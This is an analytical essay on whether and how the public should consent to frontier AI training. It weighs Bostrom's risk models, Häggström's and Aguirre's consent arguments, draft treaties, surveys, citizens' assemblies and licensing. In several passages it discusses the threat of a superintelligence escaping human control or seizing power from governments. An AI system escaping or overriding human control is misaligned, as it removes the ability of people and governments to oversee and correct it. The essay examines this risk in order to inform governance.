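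Bostrom became famous partly for stressing how many future lives extinction would prevent. According to Häggström, he once conservatively estimated that 10¹⁶ people could live on Earth in the future. By that estimate, a one-in-a-million risk of extinction means an expected loss of 10 billion lives, as many as die in 160 years at the present rate. In the new paper, Bostrom notes that his earlier work found very long delays could be best if they made extinction less likely.

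Bostrom works out what follows from one moral view, which is normal in philosophy, and he states this restriction in his subtitle. But it would be a mistake to read the paper as advice on what humanity should do, because most people care about what happens after they die, at least to their grandchildren, and would not regard human extinction as merely eight billion early deaths.

Another objection holds even if only living people count. Suppose a launch would kill 97 percent of people, chosen at random, and give the remaining 3 percent another 1,400 years. Each person's remaining life expectancy would be 3 percent of 1,400, or 42 years, slightly more than the 40 they have now. Under the simple model, it is therefore acceptable to kill about 7.8 billion people so that 240 million can live for centuries. A launch with a 97 percent chance of killing everyone gets the same score.

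Almost everyone would call the certain massacre monstrous. But the gamble on everyone's lives looks worse in at least one way, since survivors of the massacre could have children and keep civilisation going. If the massacre is unacceptable, it is hard to see how the gamble could be better. The objection also applies at lower risks. If a model makes a 20 percent chance of extinction acceptable, it also makes killing one person in five acceptable.

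Defenders of the model can reply that it measures only life expectancy. Deliberately killing people can be much worse than taking a risk with a technology meant to help them, even if both have the same effect on life expectancy. People may also object to the massacre because it treats victims and survivors so unequally, and there is no such inequality if everybody dies. These are good replies, but they show that we can't use the model to decide which gambles are permissible. Frick's ex ante contractualism faced a similar problem with the lethal medical lottery.

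### The patient nobody asks

A heart patient decides whether to have an operation, but Bostrom "says not a word about consent" to the risks of AI. This is the main complaint in *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström's reply to him. Häggström wants a solid majority of people on Earth to agree, but does not think everyone must. He also doubts Bostrom's modelling assumptions about what people want. He expects the average person would think it insane to be asked to accept even a 1 percent chance that AI kills everyone by 2030 in exchange for a life of 1,000 years.

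Bostrom could answer that patients need to know the odds before they decide, and that his calculations are useful whoever makes the decision. That seems right. A doctor who explains why an operation is worth the risk hasn't forced anyone to have it. But a doctor who calculated that surgery would add years to a patient's life would still need the patient's permission to operate.

The comparison also obscures differences in health among the eight billion patients. Suppose again that a launch now carries a 20 percent risk. A healthy 20-year-old has only a 0.07 percent chance of dying this year, so in Bostrom's terms it is worth waiting a year even if that only cuts the risk to 19.9 percent. Someone with a 10 percent chance of dying should wait only if the risk falls to about 11 percent. Bostrom acknowledges these conflicts between young and old, healthy and sick. A surgeon never has to settle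 them because each patient can choose a different date, but superintelligence would arrive for everyone at once.

### The Faust parameter

In 2023 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson coined the term "Faust parameter" for the highest chance of human extinction that a person would accept in return for the benefits of AI. The name refers to the scholar in German legend who sells his soul to the devil. Aaronson put his own Faust parameter at 2 percent, reasoning that humanity faces other threats to its survival and AI might help avert them.

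A 2 percent chance of killing everyone amounts to 160 million expected deaths, and Compton's supposed limit for the atomic bomb was several thousand times stricter. But Aaronson was judging the whole of AI development, including its possible benefits, and he did name a number. Häggström declines to name his own. He says only that it is far below the current risk, which he puts at more than 10 percent, and that developers should have to show that the risk is small before they deploy a model.

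Häggström warns against applying the limit on acceptable risk to each new model separately. If a 2 percent risk is acceptable for GPT-5, it is presumably acceptable for GPT-6 and for every new version of Claude or Gemini. The chance of surviving n releases is then 0.98^n, so the chance of extinction is 18 percent after 10 releases and 51 percent after 35. To keep the total risk over 35 releases to 2 percent, the risk from each could be no more than about one in 1,700.

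This calculation assumes that the risks are independent, which they may not be. The 2 percent may reflect doubt about whether a particular training method is safe at all. If the method is safe, repeating it adds no danger, and each harmless release is some evidence that it is safe. But each new generation of models can do things that the last one couldn't, so part of the risk is new every time.

The more practical problem is that nobody tracks the total risk. Anthropic assesses its own models, and other companies assess theirs. Each could truthfully report a low risk while the combined risk grew to a level none of them would accept.

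### Who decides now

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the company wanted the time mainly to protect the model from theft and to improve its alignment. No particular incident prompted the decision. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help build later ones.

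In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He argues that the risk depends on how carefully developers train, test and guard their models, and he believes that good choices can make it very small. This is a fair criticism of anyone who treats the risk as a single fixed probability, though Bostrom's later models also let the risk fall with effort. But if the risk depends on these choices, it matters more who makes them. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, and as things stand Anthropic would be the judge of that.

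He does want governments to take over part of the decision. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that his proposals include compulsory testing by public agencies or licensed outsiders, and evaluators inside the companies with the same access as employees. He would also bar companies from training or deploying models above certain levels of ability unless their safety and security had improved to match. This rule would apply before release, when third parties are already exposed.

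A few hours after Amodei's announcement, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, and a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. They suggest measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text.

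*People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026), a commentary on the proposal, calls it "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". That is fair if the companies set the limits and decide when to raise them, but too harsh if somebody independent sets them and can refuse to raise them. A limit that rises whenever developers feel more confident would be much like the near-zero standard with the experimenter deciding what counts as zero.

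For now, executives decide, within the limits set by their boards, investors and existing laws. The delay shows that they can choose restraint, and it probably hurt Anthropic somewhat, since it came only 11 days after the company went public. But nobody outside the company could have required the delay or can extend it.

### If one company stops and the others continue

Amodei considers a complete halt "both infeasible and undesirable". One of his reasons is that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Many people in the industry argue more broadly that if their company held back, a rival would build the same thing, perhaps less carefully.

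Companies that argue that stopping alone would barely reduce the risk are partly right. Suppose five companies each independently carry a 2 percent risk of causing a catastrophe, for a combined risk of 9.6 percent. If one stops, the combined risk falls only to 7.8 percent, and people who never agreed to any of it remain almost as exposed as before. The risk could even rise if the company that stopped was the most careful and its customers and staff move to the others.

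But all five companies can make this argument, and if they all act on it, none of them will stop. Häggström compares it to always betraying the other player in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both players would do better by cooperating. He says the argument explains what companies do but does not excuse it. The industry's history also gives some reason to be suspicious of the argument. By his account, OpenAI's founders distrusted DeepMind, and Anthropic's founders distrusted OpenAI. Each group thought the technology would be safer in its own hands, so more companies joined the race.

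Amodei answers that a leading company can get others to adopt its safety practices. He asks job candidates who choose Anthropic because of a safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies soon take an interest in it. This may work for practices that are cheap or help with recruitment. It is less likely to work for a long delay, because the longer a company pauses, the more its rivals gain.

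The argument about rivals therefore supports binding rules more than it supports carrying on. Amodei accepts much of this, since he wants legislation to set the pace for everyone in the United States and wants coordination with China on safety. But he also wants to keep American export controls, which limit China's access to advanced chips. An American government that wants China to slow down will have to persuade China that the purpose is safety, while also trying to stay ahead. A similar fear of a rival helped keep American nuclear tests going in 1954.

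## Standards of consent and representation for frontier AI

Suppose an AI company proposes a training run larger than any before. Its own safety staff disagree about whether the new model could escape human control, and none of them can say how large the risk could be at most. The company wants to start next month, and its executives can currently make that decision on their own.

People have proposed several ways to give everyone else a say. The proposals differ in whom they represent, whether those people can refuse, what anyone can know when experts disagree, and what happens if no answer comes. The last difference matters because a company that is allowed to proceed until someone stops it usually will.

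### A majority of the world's population

Häggström compares AI companies to a taxi driver who reaches a canal bridge just as it begins to lift. The driver asks the family in the back whether to try to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the car. The family would refuse, but the driver at least asks them, whereas Häggström thinks Sam Altman has asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives his models might endanger.

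Häggström wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence. He sometimes calls this informed consent, but in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* he accepts that the medical concept doesn't fit projects that affect whole populations. There he asks for "democratically legitimate collective consent" and thinks companies must obtain it even if nobody dies, because success would still transform work and the rest of society.

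This standard counts foreigners equally, but it gives future people no vote and is unclear about children. About 30 percent of the world's people are under 18, so if only adults voted, more than 70 percent of them would have to say yes for the yes votes to reach half of humanity.

If a training run needed approval by a world vote, it could not start until voters approved it. But nobody holds world elections, and billions of people live in countries without free elections. Häggström writes that democratic consent would require elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters were well informed, and that neither condition holds today. It would also be absurd to hold a world vote on every large model. A vote could more sensibly settle a general rule, such as how much risk any company may take, and leave somebody else to apply it.

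### Aguirre on humanity's consent

Anthony Aguirre directs the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which campaigns against the race to superintelligence. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he argues that humanity should keep the "gates" closed to AI that combines high intelligence, generality and autonomy. He thinks any later decision to open them should be made "deliberately by humanity as a whole". In a footnote he calls it "deeply wrong" that nearly all of humanity is now sidelined, and says that groups left out of the discussion should demand to be let in.

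*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) lists Aguirre's essay under the subtitle "ASI without humanity's consent is theft" (ASI is artificial superintelligence). The essay's own subtitle is about closing the gates, and its argument is about control more than property. Aguirre expects people to lose control of a superintelligence whether it seizes power or they gradually hand power to it. The American government and the Chinese Communist Party would lose control too, so he describes AI companies as taking part in "the potential overthrow of world governments, including their own".

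On this argument, companies would need permission even if they could show that nobody would die, because a superintelligence that treated everyone well would still have taken the most important decisions away from them.

Rost's work suggests another reason to seek consent first. People delegate power to central banks and courts because they can watch what these institutions do, judge their record and take the power back. They might not be able to do any of this with a system far more intelligent than they are. A parliament can repeal a bad law, and a research subject can leave a study, but people might be unable to withdraw their consent to superintelligence. That is a good reason to require wider agreement than an ordinary law needs.

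Aguirre doesn't describe a vote or any other procedure by which humanity would decide. In the meantime, he wants people to act through their governments.

### Approval by governments

If Steel's argument about mosquito releases also holds for AI, an American company that obeys American law already has Americans' permission to expose them to the technology's risks. That is hard to accept when Congress has never seriously decided whether companies may take those risks. Steel could reply that Congress is free to act and that voters can replace its members. But a national government can't accept the risks on behalf of foreigners, who make up about 96 percent of the people exposed.

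A treaty could reach further, and like the Principle of Respect for climate experiments, it would rely on governments to speak for their people. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, contains a draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence. The draft sorts training runs by the total calculations they use, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP).

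| Size of training run | Rule in the draft treaty |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |

The company's record run would far exceed the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, which developers had already passed by 2025. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, used about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The limit would apply without anyone having to estimate the run's risk or ask the public about it. Aguirre proposes a much higher starting cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, more than any system had used when he wrote, so it might or might not stop the run.

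Inspectors could check compliance because large training runs need thousands of specialised chips. The draft bans anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

A fixed cap gets weaker as methods improve. Aguirre cites a study of image recognition in which the computation needed to reach a given level of performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the same held for frontier AI, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in five years' time would achieve what takes about 10²⁶ now. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research into better algorithms. Such a restriction is much more intrusive than counting chips, because it limits what scientists may study and publish.

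The United States and China would be the first members of the council that runs the treaty. Other powerful states might join the council later, and as many countries as possible would sign the treaty. The two countries have a little over a fifth of the world's people, and China's government doesn't face free elections. Scher and colleagues defend the arrangement because it reflects who has power over AI, and they want few parties involved so that the rules can change quickly. This is tolerable while the council only forbids things. But if it raised the threshold, two governments could accept a risk on behalf of Brazilians and Nigerians whose own governments had no vote on the council.

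### The political proposals of late 2026

No government has adopted such a treaty, but in September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. According to *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (Reason, 2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligence and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI and set up a federal department for it. The pause would presumably stop the company's run. But the bill has not become law, and Casar said in November that his priority for the next Congress was a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

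Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants governments to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The UK Prime Minister's Office (2026) announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. A company that signed up might have to admit that its staff couldn't put an upper limit on the risk, and to let outsiders examine the run, but nothing announced so far would let those outsiders forbid it.

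Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Trump said afterwards they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", and that China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control". Neither government published a binding rule for companies. Axios (2026) had reported in September that the two countries would hold a regular dialogue on AI and open a channel for reporting incidents. Any treaty would need both governments, but at present their talks give the public no means of opposing a training run.

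### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, launched in October 2025, makes consent a condition of building superintelligence. It calls for a ban until scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and controllable, and there is "strong public buy-in". The signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Prince Harry, and political opponents such as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice. Rost reports over 133,000 signatures by April 2026.

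Under the Statement, scientists and the public each have a veto over lifting the ban on superintelligence. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the Statement, described it as "simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures". His description leaves out the public's veto, which would keep the ban in place if scientists thought superintelligence safe but the public still didn't want it.

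The company's run would fail the scientific condition, since even its own staff don't agree, and the ban would stay in place if no answer came. But the company could say it isn't building superintelligence. The Statement's introduction describes superintelligence as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, while the press release *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) requires only "most". A model could meet the looser definition long before the stricter one, and nobody can be sure before training which it will meet.

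The Statement also does not specify whose buy-in counts or how to measure it. This vagueness probably helped attract such different signatories, but a government would have to settle both points to turn the Statement into law.

### What surveys show

FLI published a poll alongside the Statement. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) covers 2,000 American adults surveyed between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Only 5 percent supported the current, largely unregulated development of advanced AI, and 73 percent wanted strong regulation. The headline result was that 64 percent opposed developing superhuman AI for now. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* divides this group into 30 percent who thought nobody should ever develop it and 34 percent who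 would allow it once someone had confirmed that it was safe and controllable. (FLI is a donor to Transformer's publisher.)

Campaigners have overstated these results. In the press release, Aguirre complained that no AI developer had been "asking humanity if this is OK", and said that FLI had asked and people found it unacceptable, but FLI had asked only Americans. Its president, Max Tegmark, said that 95 percent of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence, apparently counting everyone except the 5 percent who liked things as they were. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz presents the 64 percent as agreement with the Statement, although that result concerns safety and not public buy-in.

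Almost anyone will agree that a dangerous technology should be safe first, so a survey is fairer if it also presents the case against each option. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely American voters on 10 and 11 June 2026. Most of its policy questions asked them to choose between options, each presented with the strongest objection to it. Voters preferred required safeguards to both no regulation and a ban. The sample was drawn from volunteers on online panels, and the margin of error was 4.2 percentage points.

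The Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland surveyed 1,202 adults in July and August 2025. Its director, Steven Kull, concluded that Americans are wary of government regulation but warier of AI without constraints. Majorities of both Republicans and Democrats supported a treaty against lethal autonomous weapons. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) also found mixed views about AI's future effects.

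Together, these surveys suggest that most Americans would accept more capable AI under certain conditions. The company in the example can't meet the safety condition, so about two-thirds of Americans would probably tell it to wait. But the company isn't bound by survey results, and the respondents had no chance to hear from its engineers or question them.

Silence is weak evidence of consent, because people may not protest an outcome they think is inevitable, even if they haven't agreed to it. A Future of Life Institute poll (2025) found that half of Americans expected companies to develop expert-level AI with minimal safeguards.

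### Citizens' assemblies

In a citizens' assembly, members of the public chosen by lottery hear evidence on a question and discuss it before making recommendations. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Supercooperation*, an account of a workshop in July 2026, describes an assembly in which 50 randomly chosen residents of a Seoul district discussed climate policy. Other residents could send in opinions through a website, where AI sorted and summarised them for the members. Workshop participants heard that assemblies work because people reflect, listen and change their minds.

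Fifty people are enough for a good discussion but too few to represent a divided public reliably. If 55 percent of the world opposed the company's run, a random group of 50 would have about a one in five chance of starting with a majority in favour. For a group of 1,000, the chance would be below one in 1,000, but its members would have to talk in small groups.

In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Hélène Landemore, a political theorist who helps design citizens' assemblies, proposes consulting the whole world in three stages. First, AI companies would use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what AI should do and never do, which could yield a draft set of principles within months. Next, people would discuss the draft with each other online, with AI systems as moderators. Finally, local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible, would lead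 up to a global assembly that could approve, change or replace the text.

Some of this has precedents, which Landemore lists:

| Organiser | Year | Participants | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 2022 | Nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries | Harassment in virtual reality |
| Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project | 2023 | About 1,000 Americans | Principles for a chatbot |
| Meta | 2023 and 2024 | Over 1,000 people each time | How chatbots should behave |
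| Anthropic | 2025 | Nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries | How people use AI and what they hope for |

In the 2023 experiment, Anthropic trained a model on the public's principles, and it showed less bias than the standard model in some areas. But Anthropic did not consult the public in this way for the new constitution it published for Claude in January 2026. OpenAI also paid ten teams in 2023 to test ways of gathering public opinion. Landemore, who advised that programme, says it never grew to match the company's reach.

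People in these exercises were asked how a product should behave or what they wanted from it, but never whether a company should build a more dangerous model. A company can ask the first two questions without risking its plans. The 2025 interviews also included only Claude users, so they missed most third parties.

Landemore acknowledges that chatbots do not collect opinions neutrally. She cites an investigation by *The Economist* that compared 25 models with surveys of people in 88 countries and found that the models' values were often more extreme than the average person's. The companies would also control the questions and the summaries. A public authority should run any consultation on whether to allow a training run, even if that takes longer.

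A global assembly could include foreigners in proportion to their numbers, and organisers could appoint people to argue for children and future generations. The assembly could also question the company's divided safety staff, which poll respondents can't do. But it couldn't stop the training run. Landemore compares the force of its conclusions to that of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. No court enforces the declaration, but governments that ignore it damage their reputations. Unless a law made the company wait, it could finish training before the assembly first met.

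The people who build such tools share some of these doubts. At the Seoul workshop, 57 participants voted on 33 statements about AI and democracy. The statement with the widest agreement was that most current AI tools for cooperation will fail under real political incentives.

### A licensing body with public members

A regulator could examine each run and refuse a licence. Aguirre proposes licences in tiers, with stricter rules for more capable systems. A company would submit a safety case, a documented argument that its system is safe, for independent auditors to check. In the highest tier, it would have to offer guarantees before development began. Aguirre defines a guarantee as a numerical probability of something happening, together with "a reason to believe that number". The company in the example has neither, so it wouldn't get a licence. He would also let judges order a company to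 stop a dangerous run, which would help until such a regulator existed.

Aguirre doesn't specify who would sit on the licensing body. Experts should check the technical argument, but they have no special authority over how much danger other people should accept. Members of the public could question them about that and make sure they explained their reasons. A dozen lay members can't represent the world, though, and a national body would probably choose them all from one country. The review panel for American pathogen research has the same weakness, and it can only advise the agencies that fund the work.

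A licensing body would be the best informed of these institutions, because it could read a company's confidential test results and require employees who criticize the company to testify. Under a licensing system, the company has to wait for a decision. If a regulator instead had only a fixed period in which to object, a dangerous run could go ahead because the regulator was slow or short of staff.

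### A limit on risk without a vote

The Zika panel's near-zero standard would protect third parties without requiring anyone to consult them. Applied to AI, it would forbid any run unless the developer showed that the risk to outsiders was almost nothing. It covers foreigners, children and future people, none of whom would need a representative. One advantage in this case is that nobody has to agree on the exact limit, because a company that can't bound the risk fails whether the limit is one in a thousand or one in a million billion.

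Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that governments already have a legal duty to regulate AI to reduce the risk of human extinction. They reason that experts disagree about the probability of extinction but generally accept that it isn't zero, and that extinction would be irreversible. They regard the precautionary principle as a general principle of international law, so governments must not wait for scientific certainty before acting. They combine this principle with the human right to life, which obliges states to protect people as well as not to kill them.

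If Druzin and colleagues are right, an elected government couldn't excuse inaction by saying that voters hadn't asked for regulation. But they acknowledge that lawyers still dispute the exact content of the precautionary principle. A duty to reduce a risk is also weaker than a duty to bring it almost to zero, so their argument supports some limit on risk but doesn't show where it should be.

The main objection to a near-zero limit is that it could become a permanent ban that nobody voted for. If experts never learn to put an upper bound on the risk, no company could ever train a larger model, even if most people on Earth wanted one. The surveys suggest that Americans would accept strict safeguards, but in that case no safeguard could satisfy the limit.

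### How the standards compare

| Standard | Who has a say | Who can refuse the run | What happens if nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| World majority | Adults everywhere | Voters | The company waits |
| National law as it stands | Citizens of one country | Their government, if it passes a law | The run goes ahead |
| US–China treaty | Mainly two governments | The treaty bans it | The ban stays |
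| Statement on Superintelligence | Scientists and an undefined public | Either group | The ban stays |
| Citizens' assembly | People chosen by lottery | Nobody, unless a law makes its decision binding | The run goes ahead |
| Licensing body | Experts and a few members of the public | The body | The company waits |
| Near-zero limit | Nobody | Whoever enforces the limit | The company waits |

With the institutions that exist now, the standards that represent people best are the least able to stop anything, but some of the standards could be combined. Voters or an assembly could decide how much risk is acceptable and for what purpose, a licensing body could judge whether a particular run meets that limit, and a treaty could apply the limit abroad. This would avoid asking billions of people about a technical document and prevent a company from choosing the limit for itself.

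### Whether the public knows enough

Most people know little about how companies train AI, and a vote might depend on what they have seen in films or advertising. This objection to a vote is partly right, which is why Häggström asks for a well-informed electorate.

But the decision requires judging both how likely a disaster is and how much risk is worth taking. Experts know more about the likelihood, but this doesn't entitle them to decide what risk everyone else should bear. Rost notes that the philosopher David Estlund calls this mistake the "expert/boss fallacy". In this case, even the experts can't estimate the likelihood, and any voter can understand that.

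Voters could still refuse a run that would have been safe and useful, as some people refuse modified mosquitoes because of false stories. They could usually correct that mistake by allowing the run later, when they knew more, but they might have no chance to correct the mistake of approving a dangerous one.

### If rivals go ahead

A country that refused the run on its own might gain very little safety. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, another developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. An American vote against the run would therefore protect people only briefly, in the United States or elsewhere.

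Aguirre doubts that anyone can win the race. He sees four ways for it to end: the competitors stop by agreement or under outside force, one of them gets ahead and stops the rest, they destroy each other's ability to continue, or several reach superintelligence at about the same time. A country about to win would alarm its rivals whether or not it could control its AI, since an uncontrolled system threatens everyone and a controlled one threatens the winner's enemies. Nuclear-armed rivals might attack before the country won.

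This argument is persuasive only to governments that share its assumptions. A leader who believes that their scientists could control a superintelligence and that rivals wouldn't dare attack still has a reason to race. Aguirre hopes that leaders will change their minds as they did late in the Cold War, when they realised that nuclear winter would ruin even a country whose attack went unanswered.

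If they do, AI may be easier to police than most dangerous research. One company, ASML, makes the machines that etch advanced chips, and another, TSMC, makes most of the chips. Two governments could watch a few factories and the largest data centres, whereas nobody can supervise every laboratory that might alter a virus.

### The cost of waiting

Aguirre argues that humanity can wait until advanced AI is safe, and "almost everyone will still get to reap the rewards". That is true of a short delay, but at the death rate behind Bostrom's argument, more than a billion people, or about one in seven of those now alive, would die during a 20-year delay. Scher and colleagues accept that the halt they propose might last for decades.

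Aguirre concedes that slower medical progress is "a real cost", but replies that narrower AI could provide much of the benefit. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, used about a hundred-thousandth of the computation that went into GPT-4. Even the draft treaty would have allowed a run of AlphaFold's size without approval. But nobody knows whether such tools could cure most diseases, let alone ageing.

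The objection is strongest against an indefinite ban and weaker against asking for consent, which might take months. If the company's run were certain to end all death at once, each month of delay would mean about five million more deaths, but nobody expects that of a single training run. Seriously ill people, who have the most to gain from going ahead, would also have a vote, and the run could proceed if they persuaded enough others that the risk was worth taking.
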